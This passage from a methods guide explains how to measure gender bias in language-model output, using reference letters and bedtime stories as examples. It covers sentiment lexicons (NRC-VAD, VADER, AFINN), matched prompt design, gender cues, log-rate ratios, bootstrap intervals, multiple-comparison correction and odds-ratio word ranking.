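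About 20,000 of the entries come from version 1, for which *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) used best-worst scaling, in which raters look at a few words together and pick the highest and the lowest. Version 2 combines these with newer scores, which come from a seven-point scale, and a 0.5 from one method may not mean quite the same as a 0.5 from the other. This hardly matters for an average over thousands of words, but it is a reason to be cautious about a small difference between two words.

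This lexicon's instructions to raters put happiness and goodness under positive feelings, but also brilliance, greatness and superiority, and they put insignificance and inferiority under negative ones. So praise for talent can raise a valence score as well as praise for kindness. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) cites earlier research that argued valence is the largest component of warmth, which would still make valence closer to warmth than to talent.

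Versions of the lexicon exist in over 100 other languages. Mohammad (2018), in *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon*, explains that he made them by translating the English terms with Google Translate, so a Spanish word has the rating English speakers gave its English counterpart.

### What dominance adds

The lexicon also rates each term for arousal (how active or calm it is) and dominance (how powerful, competent or in control it is). Mohammad told raters to rate dominance separately from pleasantness, with the examples of a flower petal (positive and weak) and a tyrant (negative and strong).

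The dominance score is useful for letter B, where "attacks" and "defeats" are unpleasant words about a powerful person. James looks worse than Anna on valence alone, but adding dominance makes him look forceful, which is closer to what the letter says about him.

Valence and dominance scores are correlated. *Ousiometrics* (2021) examined about 20,000 words from version 1 and treats this correlation as a flaw in the whole framework. Words like "success" score high on both dimensions, and it takes dominant but unpleasant words like "dictator" and "murderous" to separate them. A text full of pleasant words therefore tends to score somewhat high on dominance too. An evaluator who finds a dominance gap should check whether it remains among texts with similar valence.

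Low dominance scores also need careful interpretation in stories for children. Mohammad's instructions list "cared-for" and "guided" as examples of weakness, next to "submissive" and "incompetent". A bedtime story in which a parent guides a daughter through a forest could therefore score lower on dominance, though some readers would see nothing weak in being guided.

### How VADER scores a sentence

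Mohammad advises against drawing conclusions about a single sentence from the ratings of its words. VADER, a free program that Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built for social media posts, does score single sentences, using a few grammar rules meant to make up for the missing context.

VADER's list has just over 7,500 words, abbreviations and emoticons. Ten raters scored each candidate from −4 to 4, and Hutto and Gilbert dropped those whose ratings averaged zero or varied widely. "Okay" scores 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

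The program looks up the rating of each word in the text and then adjusts it. The table gives the adjustments from the version in NLTK, a popular language toolkit for Python. They come from *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues.

| Feature of the text | Adjustment |
| --- | --- |
| Intensifier before the word ("very", "extremely") | Moves the rating 0.293 further from zero |
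| Softener before the word ("slightly", "somewhat") | Moves the rating 0.293 towards zero |
| Negation up to three words before ("not", "never", "without") | Multiplies the rating by −0.74 |
| Word in capitals, if the rest of the text is not | Moves the rating 0.733 further from zero |
| "But" | Halves the ratings before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5 |
| Exclamation marks | Each moves the total 0.292 further from zero, up to four |

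An intensifier two words away has 95% of its full effect, and one three words away has 90%. After these adjustments the program adds up the ratings, applies the exclamation marks to the total, and converts the total x into a score between −1 and 1:

score = x / √(x² + 15)

Several of the program's constants come from an experiment. Hutto and Gilbert took 30 tweets, wrote variations of each with more exclamation marks, capitals or intensifiers, and had 30 people rate them. Capitals made a tweet 0.733 points stronger on average, so the program adds 0.733. Raters judged the third exclamation mark to add 0.208 points, less than the 0.291 for the first, but the program gives each the same weight.

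The rules matter less than the word ratings. When Hutto and Gilbert added the rules to various word lists and learned models, correlations with human ratings rose by an average of 5.2%. Reference letters seldom use capitals or exclamation marks for emphasis, so nearly all of the rules' effect will come from those for negation, intensifiers and "but". Some of these rules suit American English best. For example, "quite" is on the list of intensifiers, but "quite good" in a British reference expresses reservations.

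### Scoring the two letters

AFINN, another valence list, has about 2,500 words, according to *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey of the field. Each word is rated with a whole number from −5 to 5. "Caring" is rated 2, and in the copy that the Apache Software Foundation keeps with its code, "arrogant" is rated −2 and "attacks" −1. These three entries are enough to show what can go wrong with letters A and B.

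In letter A, "caring" and "arrogant" cancel out if the evaluator just adds the ratings, although the letter says that Anna is never arrogant. VADER's negation rule corrects this, and it can be applied to these ratings because Hutto and Gilbert's rules also work with other word lists. "Never" changes the rating of "arrogant" from −2 to 1.48, which raises the total to 3.48 and gives a score of 3.48 / √(3.48² + 15), or about 0.67.

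None of the rules corrects the score of letter B. The word "attacks" alone gives James a total of −1 and a score of −0.25. If "hard", "problems" and "defeats" are also rated −1 each, the sentence "He attacks hard problems and defeats them" has a total of −4 and a score of about −0.72, which is strongly negative even though the sentence only praises him. "Ambitious" and "leader" would each need a rating as high as that of "caring" just to bring the whole letter to zero.

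This happens because praise for competence often mentions what the person overcame, such as problems, diseases, crises or rivals, and the words for these are unpleasant. In AFINN, "cancer" scores −1 and "brilliant" scores 4, so if a letter calls an oncologist brilliant and mentions cancer four times, those words add up to zero. Praise for kindness needs fewer unpleasant words. If a model writes more about difficult work for men and more about helpfulness for women, the valence scores could show a bias against men even though the men's letters were more useful to have.

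An evaluator can partly fix this by removing topic words like "cancer" and "problem" from the list before scoring, as with the warmth dictionaries, or by reporting dominance alongside valence, so that forceful praise shows up in at least one of the scores. Removing "attacks" and "defeats" is riskier, because in a story about a bully those words have the negative sense the raters had in mind.

### Why long texts all score near 1

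VADER's last step squeezes large totals together. Take two reference letters with totals of 20 and 24. Their scores are

20 / √(400 + 15) ≈ 0.982 and 24 / √(576 + 15) ≈ 0.987.

The second letter has 20% more positive wording, but its score is only about 0.005 higher. For two short sentences with totals of 2 and 6, the same four-point difference raises the score from 0.46 to 0.84. A polite reference letter can reach a total of 20 within two paragraphs, since that takes only eleven words as positive as "good". An evaluator who scores whole letters may find that those for women and those for men both average 0.98 and conclude that the model treats them alike.

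A different problem with short texts is that length itself raises the score. A letter with a total of 5 scores 0.79, and one twice as long with the same density of positive words scores 0.93. Trix and Psenka found that real letters for men were longer, and a model that copied this pattern would seem to write more positively about men for that reason alone.

The code has two further quirks that matter only in longer texts. It splits the whole letter at the first "but" and applies the rule to everything before and after it. Suppose a letter has ten rated words, each scored 1.9, for a total of 19. A "but" just after the first raises the total to 26.6, and a "but" just before the last lowers it to 11.4, whatever the "but" introduces. The code also locates a repeated word by its first occurrence. If a letter says that Anna is never arrogant and later complains about an arrogant rival, the code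 counts both uses as praise.

These problems are unsurprising because VADER was made for tweets. Hutto and Gilbert tested it on tweets and on single sentences from reviews and newspaper editorials, and vaderSentiment's documentation, *About the Scoring*, recommends the score as a measure for a given sentence. The simplest remedy is to split each letter into sentences, score them separately and average the results. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Bias in Social Media Sentiment Analysis* (Yeganegi, Hassani and Komendantova, 2025) describes this as the usual way to get a document's score from its sentences. VADER also outputs the shares of a text that are positive, neutral and negative. Those shares don't grow with length, so they could also be used for whole letters, though the rule for "but" still affects them.

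### Three ways to average

Lists such as the NRC lexicon come without a formula, so the evaluator has to choose one. The plain mean adds up the ratings and divides by the number of words in the text. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) uses this method for social media posts. Another option is to divide by the number of rated words only. The third gives strong words more weight:

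weighted mean = Σ sign(w) · w² / Σ |w|

where w is a word's rating and sign(w) is 1 for a positive rating and −1 for a negative one. Dhamala, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, a test of bias in generated text, use it for valence. They introduced the same formula for another word-level score because most words in a text are neutral and pull a plain average towards zero.

Suppose a text contains just four words, with ratings of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.8. The plain mean is −0.125. The weighted mean is (0.03 − 0.64) / 1.1, or about −0.55. If the text has six more words that are not in the lexicon, the three formulas all give different results:

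| Formula | Score of the ten-word text |
| --- | --- |
| Plain mean over all ten words | −0.05 |
| Mean over the four rated words | −0.125 |
| Magnitude-weighted mean | −0.55 |

The weighted mean depends heavily on a few extreme words. Eight words at 0.1 balance one word at −0.8 in the mean over rated words, but it takes 64 in the weighted mean. That may be right for an insult, which readers remember after a page of pleasantries. It is less suitable for letter B, where a word like "attacks" could outweigh a lot of mild praise.

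The plain mean can also mislead if the scale is not centred on zero. Mohammad gives version 1 of the NRC lexicon a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the most unpleasant rating. If an evaluator adds up these ratings and divides by the number of words in the text, every word missing from the lexicon counts as a 0, so a letter with many surnames and technical terms scores as unpleasant. Version 2 centres the scale on zero, which makes missing words count as neutral. The weighted formula also needs a centred scale, because no word can have a negative score on a scale from 0 to 1.

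For comparing letters, the mean over rated words is the most sensible default. It doesn't grow with length or depend on how many names a letter contains, and anyone can work out which words caused a difference. Reporting the weighted mean as well takes little extra work. If the two means differ on which gender scores higher, a few strong words are probably responsible, and the evaluator should read them.

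### Where "positive" begins

Many studies label each text as positive, neutral or negative and compare the percentages instead of reporting average scores. This requires cut-offs. Hutto and Gilbert used 0.05 and −0.05 in their paper. The program's documentation gives 0.5 and −0.5 as typical values, and Dhamala and colleagues also chose 0.5, after looking at some texts with known labels.

The two cut-offs can classify the same praise differently. If "good" is the only rated word in a sentence, the sentence scores 0.44, which is positive by the first cut-off and neutral by the second. "Very good" scores 0.49, which is still neutral by the second cut-off, but a referee who adds an exclamation mark raises the score to 0.54, which is positive. A sentence with "great" scores 0.62, which is positive by both cut-offs even without "very" or an exclamation mark.

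A cut-off can reverse a gender gap. Here are invented scores for five sentences about women and five about men:

- Women: 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60
- Men: −0.10, 0.02, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70

| Measure | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Positive with a cut-off of 0.05 | 100% | 60% |
| Positive with a cut-off of 0.5 | 20% | 60% |

With one cut-off for labelling a sentence positive, the model favours women by 40 percentage points, and with the other it favours men by 40. The average scores are almost the same, but the sentences about women are all mildly positive, while those about men are either flat or enthusiastic. Yeganegi and colleagues warn in general terms that such labels are highly sensitive to the cut-off.

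Dhamala and colleagues took the openings of Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and had language models of the time, including GPT-2, complete them. VADER, with a cut-off of 0.5, classed 77% of the texts as neutral. Positive texts made up 17.8% of those about women and 17.0% of those about men, a difference that chance could easily explain. Negative texts made up 4.7% of those about women and 6.9% of those about men, a statistically significant difference.

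They also scored valence with predicted word ratings and the weighted mean. By this measure, positive texts were more common for men in five of the six sources, by 10 percentage points in the original Wikipedia sentences and by nearly 8 in GPT-2's. Negative texts were also more common for men, in all six. The texts would therefore seem to favour men if only the positive shares were reported, and women if only the negative shares were. The two methods differ in word list, formula and cut-off, so it is impossible to tell which of these made them disagree about positive texts. High-dominance texts were more common for women in five of the six sources, contrary to the stereotype.

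Percentages are easier to explain to a manager than an average of 0.33. But the evaluator should choose the cut-off before seeing the gap, and report the averages and the results for at least one other cut-off alongside the percentages.

### Whether the raters' own views of women and men get in

If raters feel more warmly about women than about men, they might rate the word "woman" higher than "man". Two texts that differ only in that word would then get different valence scores. Yeganegi and colleagues describe this as a known way for gender bias to enter word lists, since the ratings come from surveys and reflect the attitudes of the people who answer them.

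The wording of the rating task affects which attitudes the scores reflect. Raters for one widely used list of about 14,000 words reported how they themselves felt while reading each word, according to the instructions in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024). Of those raters, 60% were women. Mohammad told raters to choose the answer that most English speakers would agree with, and Hutto and Gilbert asked what "most other people" would choose. Asking about other people reduces the influence of any one rater's opinions, but it may also lead raters to report stereotypes they don't share. Mohammad acknowledges that gender and racial biases may still affect his ratings, and asks users to take care with words that name a group of people.

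There is some direct evidence that raters' backgrounds matter. Mohammad found statistically significant demographic differences in how far people share an understanding of valence and dominance. *Norms of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance for 20,000 Words* (Mohammad, 2019) lists age, gender and personality among them. This does not show that prejudice changes the ratings, because women and men could differ over words for sport or illness and still agree completely on "woman" and "man".

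Yeganegi and colleagues ran a more direct test. They wrote sentences such as "My wife is in an earthquake" and replaced "wife" with "husband", "spouse", "daughter", "son" and other words for relatives and partners. VADER scored every version as fully neutral, which in its code means that no word in the sentence had a rating. So these words can't bias a VADER score. The test doesn't cover adjectives such as "ambitious" or "bossy", and its result doesn't extend to the NRC lexicon, whose maker set out to cover common English words in general.

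Yeganegi and colleagues also propose an index that an evaluator can compute for any scoring method:

index = |original − neutral| + |swapped − neutral|

"Original" is the score of a sentence as written, "swapped" is its score with the gendered words exchanged, and "neutral" is its score with the gendered words replaced by words like "spouse" or "child". An index of zero means the gendered words make no difference to the score.

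Even a small difference in these ratings can skew the comparison. Suppose "daughter" had a rating 0.2 higher than "son", and each story used the word five times among 100 rated words. The average ratings of each pair of stories would then differ by 0.01 even if the stories were otherwise identical. Generating more stories would not average this difference out. The safest approach is to replace names, pronouns and words like "daughter" with the same placeholder in both texts before scoring. Dhamala and colleagues did this for names, using "Person" as the placeholder.

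A placeholder can't correct for each word having only one rating. "Ambitious" has the same rating in a letter about Anna as in a letter about James, but a hiring committee that dislikes ambition in women would read the word less favorably in Anna's letter.

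## Generating matched texts and computing the gender difference

A dictionary or valence list can score a single text, but measuring a gender difference takes many texts and a fair way to compare them. Researchers usually send a model pairs of prompts that are identical except for the gender cue, count the words that match the list in the texts it returns, and compare the rates for women and men. Mistakes in the early steps, such as prompts that differ in more than gender, look like bias in the results, and no statistical test will reveal them.

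### Fix the dictionary before generating anything

The evaluator should first write down the chosen dictionary, the main comparison, and small details such as how to count phrases. Muthukumarana and colleagues, for example, count a phrase on their lists as one match and don't count its words again. Another team that counted both could get different totals from the same stories.

The evaluator can generate a few dozen pilot texts to look for bad entries in the word lists, as long as nobody compares the genders at that point and the pilot texts stay out of the final sample. The evaluator should also remove words that name a gender or a relationship, such as "brother" from a list of sociable words, because the prompt can cause them to appear in the text.

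### Write prompts that differ only in the gender cue

The safest way to match prompts is to write one template and let a program fill in the gaps. The bedtime-story template has gaps for the narrator, the country and the child's gender. With 12 narrators and 35 countries, it gives 420 matched pairs per model. Wan and colleagues combined two names with five ages and 12 occupations to make 60 pairs of reference letters.

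Prompts written one by one can contain errors that are hard to spot. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set of 9,450 prompts whose other wording changed along with race and gender. Army recruits aged 60 were "young" in some versions and "elderly" in others. The clumsy form "a(n)" appeared in 27% of the prompts about men and 33% of those about women. A model could respond to any of these differences, and the evaluator would attribute the effect to gender. A program can catch such differences in a second by comparing the two finished prompts in each pair word by word.

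The rest of the template also matters, even though it is the same for both genders. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, gave nine models sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. Mentioning things stereotyped as female raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%, although the person only passed by them. In a matched pair, both prompts mention the store, so it can't create a gender gap on its own, but it might make the gap larger or smaller. A gap found with one occupation or setting may therefore not hold for others.

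A template with only a name and an age doesn't resemble the CVs that users often paste in. To test more realistic prompts, Wan and colleagues took biographies from Wikipedia, made a male and a female version of each by swapping the name and the gendered words, and asked for a letter based on each version. Such swaps need checking by hand because some facts no longer make sense afterwards. If a biography describes a man who played in a women's football league, for example, the model might well comment on it.

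### Names, pronouns and role words

Each kind of gender cue also tells the model something else.

| Cue | Example | What else it changes | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First name | Anna or James | Age, race, popularity of the name | Many names, balanced on these |
| Pronoun | "her work" or "his work" | Very little | Check that the texts keep it |
| Role word | daughter or son, wife or husband | Family ties and the duties people expect | Mask the word before scoring |
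| Explicit label | "a female student" | Draws attention to gender | Repeat with a subtler cue |
| Writing style | The user's own way of writing | Tone, length, complexity | Keep it the same in both prompts |

Names are the most natural way to indicate gender in a reference letter, but they are also the most confounded cue. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between pairs of first names to fill a gap in a sentence. Over 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were less stereotypically male, older, more popular and white. Gender had the largest effect, but the other effects were also measurable. A study with one name per gender, such as Kelly and Joseph, therefore can't separate the effect of gender from those of other differences between the names, however many letters it generates.

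*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) has a good method for choosing names. It takes them from North Carolina voter registrations, keeps those for which at least 90% of the voters with that name share the same gender and ethnicity, and assigns each name the average age of its voters. It then samples five names for each attribute while holding the other attributes constant.

Pronouns carry the least extra information, and models rarely ignore them. In *ProText* (2026), a test of how models handle gender in long texts, models got a person's gender wrong less than 5% of the time when the input had gendered pronouns. When the input had none, models often added them, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. So leaving pronouns out of a prompt isn't enough to make it a gender-neutral comparison.

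Role words suit stories, since parents ask for a story for a daughter or a son. But "mother" and "father" differ in more than gender because people expect different things of each, so a model that writes about a mother cooking dinner may be responding to the role. Role words can also leave it unclear whose gender the prompt has changed. The prompt changes the listener's gender in a bedtime story and usually the candidate's in a reference letter.

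The gender varied between matched prompts can also be the user's. *It's How You Ask* (2026) independently varied the gender of the name signed under a prompt and whether the prompt's writing style was more typical of women or of men. The style changed the models' responses more than the name did. An evaluator who adds names to prompts collected from real users may therefore be testing a weak gender cue, the name, against a stronger one already present in the user's writing style.

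The choice of cue can determine whether a model appears biased. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, asked six models for feedback on 600 school essays. In one experiment they swapped gendered words in the essays, and in the other they kept the essays unchanged and varied the description of the student in the prompt. Replacing male words with female ones changed the feedback of all six models more than chance would explain, while the opposite replacement had no clear effect. Varying the description made a difference for only three models, so that experiment alone would not have revealed bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models.

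Du and colleagues' second experiment also shows how easily one cue can be mixed with another. The male student was John at an all-boys school and the female student was Emily at an all-girls school, so the three models that reacted may have reacted to the school. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversation and explicit labels on healthcare, salary and legal questions, and found that different cues led to inconsistent conclusions about personalization and bias.

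For reference letters, a large set of balanced names with matching pronouns is a sensible main cue, because it is close to how people ask for letters. A smaller second run with pronouns alone is also worth doing. If the gap appears only with names, the evaluator should describe it as an effect of those names.

### Generate several texts per prompt

With only one text per prompt, the effect of gender would be hard to separate from random variation. Muthukumarana and colleagues generated five stories per prompt at a temperature of 0.85. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature of zero, the five stories would be nearly identical, so the repeats would add almost no information.

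Du and colleagues measured this chance variation by submitting 300 of the original essays a second time, unchanged, and used the difference between the two sets of feedback as a baseline. Any evaluator can do the same with dictionary counts. If two batches of letters for Anna differ from each other as much as Anna's letters differ from James's, the gap between Anna and James is not worth reporting.

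More prompts are usually a better investment than more repeats. Suppose the true gender gap varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of τ, and the gap between two single texts from the same pair of prompts has random noise with a standard deviation of σ. With K pairs of prompts and m texts per prompt, the variance of the average gap is

τ²/K + σ²/(K × m)

Repeats shrink only the second term. *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2024) used GPT-4 to generate 360 teacher evaluations by running six pairs of prompts, one pair per university subject, thirty times each. If τ were 0.2 on the log scale explained below, the standard error with six pairs could not fall below 0.2/√6, or about 0.08, however many evaluations were generated. With a hundred pairs, the minimum would be 0.02.

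### Refusals and unequal lengths

Some of the texts will be unusable. Muthukumarana and colleagues planned 67,200 stories and removed 4,327 that were empty, shorter than 20 words, refusals or failed generations. They rightly treated these as missing rather than as having zero matches, since a zero would count a refusal to write about a girl as a story that describes her without communal words. They also dropped the remaining stories for any prompt that had no valid story for the other gender.

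If a model refuses more often for one gender, that difference is itself a finding, and excluding the refusals may leave texts that are no longer comparable. The evaluator should report the number of exclusions for each gender and each prompt.

Filters can be crude enough to reject good texts. Wan and colleagues kept a letter only if it was not empty, contained no long unbroken string of characters and included the word "recommend". About 70% of Alpaca's letters passed, but only 8% of those from Vicuna, another early open model, and they then dropped Vicuna from the study. A good letter that said "I endorse her without reservation" but never used "recommend" would have failed, so it is worth reading some rejected texts for each gender.

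Dividing by the number of words corrects for length only if longer texts have the same density of matches as shorter ones, and letters often don't. Suppose every letter has 40 words of greeting and closing with no agentic words, and 5% of the other words are agentic. A 200-word letter then has 8 matches, or 40 per 1,000 words, and a 400-word letter has 18, or 45 per 1,000. If the model writes 400-word letters for men and 200-word letters for women, the men's letters will score 12.5% higher on agency, although the body of each letter is equally agentic.

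Asking for a fixed length in the prompt reduces this problem. The bedtime-story prompt asked for 100 to 200 words, and if a story fell outside a window of 80 to 220 words, the software resent the prompt with a note about the previous length. A small drawback is that a retried prompt contains an extra instruction, so the prompts would no longer match if stories for sons needed more retries. Reporting the average length and number of retries by gender is enough to rule that out.

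### Label the texts by gender

With matched prompts, the evaluator already knows which gender each text is meant to describe. Checking that the text follows the cue is still useful, because calling Anna "he" throughout a letter is a different failure from writing a biased letter. When the prompt has no gender cue, the evaluator has to infer the gender from the text.

Chen and colleagues classified responses as female, male or neutral using two short keyword lists. A response counted as female if it contained "female", "woman", "girl", "she" or "her" and none of the male keywords, which were "male", "man", "boy", "he" and "his". It counted as male if it contained a male keyword and no female ones, and as neutral otherwise. In an audit published in October 2026, they had a Claude model check 18,240 responses, and it found 57 (0.31%) misclassified. All 57 were male or female responses that had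 been classified as neutral, mostly because the lists lack plurals such as "women".

These errors matter little because they drop a few texts without moving any from one gender to the other. But the responses in the audit were short answers to a question about gender, and reference letters are harder to label. A letter about Anna that mentions "his laboratory" contains words from both lists, so it is labelled neutral, as are most stories with both a girl and a boy. The lists are also uneven, because "her" covers both "I know her" and "her work", while the male list has "his" but not "him". For longer texts, the evaluator could add the missing forms, label each text by the pronouns that refer to its main character, and check a sample by hand.

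Labelling texts this way also means they are no longer matched. If a model writes about women mostly when the prompt mentions nursing, the texts about women will contain more words about care because of the topic. When the model's output determines which texts are about women and which are about men, comparing them can describe how the model tends to write about each, but it can't show that gender caused the difference in wording.

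### From counts to a gender difference

The calculation starts with a rate, which Muthukumarana and colleagues get by adding up all the matches for one gender and dividing by all the words:

rate = 1,000 × matches / words

Here is a constructed example. A model has written letters with a total of 8,000 words for each gender.

| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agentic matches | 160 | 184 |
| Communal matches | 240 | 200 |
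| Agentic matches per 1,000 words | 20 | 23 |
| Communal matches per 1,000 words | 30 | 25 |

The log-rate ratio compares the two rates:

log-rate ratio = ln(men's rate / women's rate)

The log-rate ratio is ln(23/20) = 0.140 for agency and ln(25/30) = −0.182 for communion. A positive value means the words are more frequent for men. The logarithm makes the measure symmetrical. If one gender has twice the rate of the other, the ratio is 2 or 0.5 depending on which gender comes first, but the log-rate ratio is 0.69 or −0.69. Raising e to the power of the log-rate ratio and subtracting one gives the percentage difference. In this example, agentic words are 15% more frequent for men, and communal words are 17% less frequent.

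A simple margin of error follows from treating the matches as random events that occur independently at a constant rate, which is the Poisson distribution. The variance of such a count is roughly the count itself, and the variance of its logarithm is roughly one divided by the count. The standard error of the log-rate ratio is therefore

√(1/men's matches + 1/women's matches)

For agency, the standard error is √(1/184 + 1/160) = 0.108. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.35. The interval for communion runs from about −0.37 to 0.005. Both intervals include zero, so neither difference is statistically significant on its own, even though gaps of 15% and 17% look large.

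The agency-to-communion balance combines the two. Men's letters have 184/200 = 0.92 agentic words for each communal word and women's have 160/240 = 0.67, so the men's ratio is 1.38 times the women's. On the log scale, the balance is just the difference between the two log-rate ratios:

0.140 − (−0.182) = 0.322, and e^0.322 = 1.38

If the two counts are independent, the 95% interval for this figure is 1.04 to 1.83, which excludes 1. The balance can be significant even when neither difference is, because the two differences point in opposite directions and so add up in the balance. Text length matters less because the number of words cancels out.

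A balance of 1.38 could also come from many more agentic words for men and no difference in communal words. In the bedtime stories, some models had similar balances but different combinations of agentic and communal rates. Evaluators who report the balance should therefore report both rates as well.

The example also shows the need for large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% difference in agency, an evaluator would need a standard error of about 0.05, which takes roughly 800 matches per gender. At about 20 matches per 1,000 words, that is 40,000 words, or a hundred 400-word letters, per gender. An evaluator who generates several texts from the same prompt would need even more.

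The comparison should always be between women and men. Wan and colleagues also used a classifier to measure how agentic ChatGPT's invented sentences were, meaning those that nothing in the biography supported. They tested whether these sentences were less agentic than the whole letter for women, and more agentic for men. The first test was highly significant. The second gave a p-value of 1.00, which in a one-sided test means that the difference went strongly the other way. So the invented sentences were less agentic than the whole letter for both genders, and the two tests don't show whether those about women were less agentic than those about men.

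### Repeated texts are not independent

The intervals above are too narrow because they are calculated as if every match were independent. Texts from one prompt have a lot in common. Twenty letters for a nurse will all contain plenty of words about care, and a letter that uses "caring" once is likely to use it again.

Prompts can also distort the estimate itself if they produce different amounts of text for each gender. Suppose letters for nurses have 40 communal words per 1,000 and letters for engineers have 20, with no gender difference in either job. After refusals, the women's texts contain 6,000 words about nurses and 2,000 about engineers, while the men's texts contain 2,000 about nurses and 6,000 about engineers. The pooled rates are then 35 for women and 25 for men, a log-rate ratio of −0.34 that comes entirely from the mix of jobs.

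A Poisson model with a separate intercept for each prompt removes this error. Muthukumarana and colleagues use the following form for each category of words:

ln(expected matches) = ln(words) + α + θ × x

Here α is the prompt's baseline, so a nursing prompt may have a high communal rate for both genders. The variable x is 1 for sons and −1 for daughters, so the adjusted log-rate ratio is 2θ. The model compares women with men only within a prompt, and it gives a gap of exactly zero for the nurses and engineers.

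The intercepts correct the estimate but don't guarantee an honest interval, because the gender gap may itself differ between prompts. A bootstrap over prompts deals with this:

1. Draw prompts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. For each prompt drawn, take all its texts for both genders.
3. Compute the log-rate ratio from these texts.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

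The bootstrap draws whole prompts to keep related texts together, since drawing single texts would treat them as independent. If the same few names appear in every prompt, the texts also form groups by name, and the evaluator should check whether the result depends on one of those names. The bootstrap also needs a reasonable number of prompts. With only six, the interval will usually be too narrow.

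If the counts in the constructed example have twice the variance that the Poisson distribution assumes, each interval on the log scale becomes about 1.4 times as wide. The interval for the balance then runs from 0.93 to 2.06, which includes 1, so the only significant result is no longer significant.

To test significance, Muthukumarana and colleagues shuffle the daughter and son labels among the stories for each prompt, recompute the difference, and count how often it is at least as large as the observed difference. This tests whether gender made a difference for the prompts in the study, while the bootstrap addresses whether the difference would hold for new prompts.

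### Correcting for many categories

An evaluator who tests twelve categories at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent and no real differences exist. The Holm correction limits this chance to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, it is raised to match.

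Suppose the p-values for ability, assertiveness, sociability and morality are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. The adjusted values are 0.016, 0.045, 0.06 and 0.20, so sociability is no longer significant.

The result depends on which tests the evaluator counts as one family. Muthukumarana and colleagues corrected across twelve word categories and, separately, across eight balances, but not across all 16 models. This is defensible if each model is a separate question, but not if someone picks out the one model with a significant result and presents it as the finding. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids most of this problem, since a single test needs no correction.

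The number of shuffles also limits how small a p-value can get. With 2,000 shuffles, the smallest p-value is 1/2,001, or 0.004 after correcting for eight tests. Muthukumarana and colleagues report this value for their main balance, so it means only that no shuffle matched the real difference.

### Letting the texts choose the words

Instead of starting from a dictionary, an evaluator can look for the words that differ most between the genders. Wan and colleagues ranked words by their odds ratio:

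odds ratio = (uses for men / all other words for men) / (uses for women / all other words for women)

Wan and colleagues counted adjectives and nouns separately, so "all other words" for an adjective means all other adjectives. In their first set of 120 letters, individual words appeared too rarely, so they computed the ratio for whole categories of words from fixed lists. The ratio was 1.18 for agentic words and 0.91 for communal words. It was between 1.06 and 1.08 for words about ability, leadership and outstanding quality, and 1.00 for professional words. The directions mostly fit the stereotype, but the paper gives no intervals, and with one name per gender, ratios this close to 1 are weak evidence.

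Wan and colleagues used the biographies to generate more than 6,000 letters with ChatGPT, enough to rank single words. The ten adjectives most typical of the women's letters included "warm", "emotional" and "stunning", but also "weekly", "multi" and "environmental". The men's ten included "humble", "generous" and "kind", which are stereotypically associated with women. Alpaca's ten for men included "orange". Wan and colleagues then tested the lists for gender associations using only the words that fitted one of their categories, which excluded words like "orange".

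Huang applied the same ratio to GPT-4's evaluations of two invented teachers, Mary Woods and John Woods. Some words about support and approachability were typical of Mary, such as "supportive" in engineering and economics. But "remarkable" was typical of John in computer science and of Mary in economics and psychology, and "active" was typical of John in economics and of Mary in engineering and education. This mixed pattern is roughly what chance would produce. Huang also sorted the words into themes by hand after seeing which gender each was typical of, which makes it easier to find a pattern.

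### Why rare words come out on top

A word used three times for men and once for women has an odds ratio of 3. If one of the three uses for men had been in a woman's letter instead, the ratio would be 1. A word used 60 times for men and 40 times for women has a ratio of only 1.5, but moving one use hardly changes it.

Rare words also produce extreme ratios by chance alone. If a word occurs four times and each use is equally likely to fall in a man's or a woman's text, there is a 62.5% chance that the split is 3 to 1 or more lopsided. Among 200 such words, about 125 would have a ratio of at least 3 in either direction, and about 25 of those would appear for only one gender, which makes the ratio zero or infinite. A top-ten list sorted by odds ratio will therefore fill with rare words even if the model treats women and men identically.

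Minimum counts don't solve this. Huang dropped words with fewer than three mentions and words with a ratio below 0.1 or above 10. The first rule still keeps a word used twice for John and once for Mary. The second removes a word used fifty times for John and never for Mary, which would be strong evidence of bias. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, point out that with any threshold, the words that barely pass it end up at the top of the list.

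### Log-odds with a Dirichlet prior

Monroe and colleagues studied how Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate talked about abortion. The odds ratio gave too much weight to rare words, and ranked "April" as more Republican than "baby". The difference in proportions gave too much weight to very common words, with "to" as the top Democratic word and "the" as the top Republican one. Deleting common words beforehand would also have deleted "her", which matters in a debate on abortion.

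Their solution has two parts. The first adds some imaginary text to each side, in which every word is as frequent as it is in a large background collection. This is the Dirichlet prior. If y is a word's count for one gender, n the total words for that gender, a the imaginary uses of the word and A the total of imaginary words, the log-odds for that gender are

ln((y + a) / (n + A − y − a))

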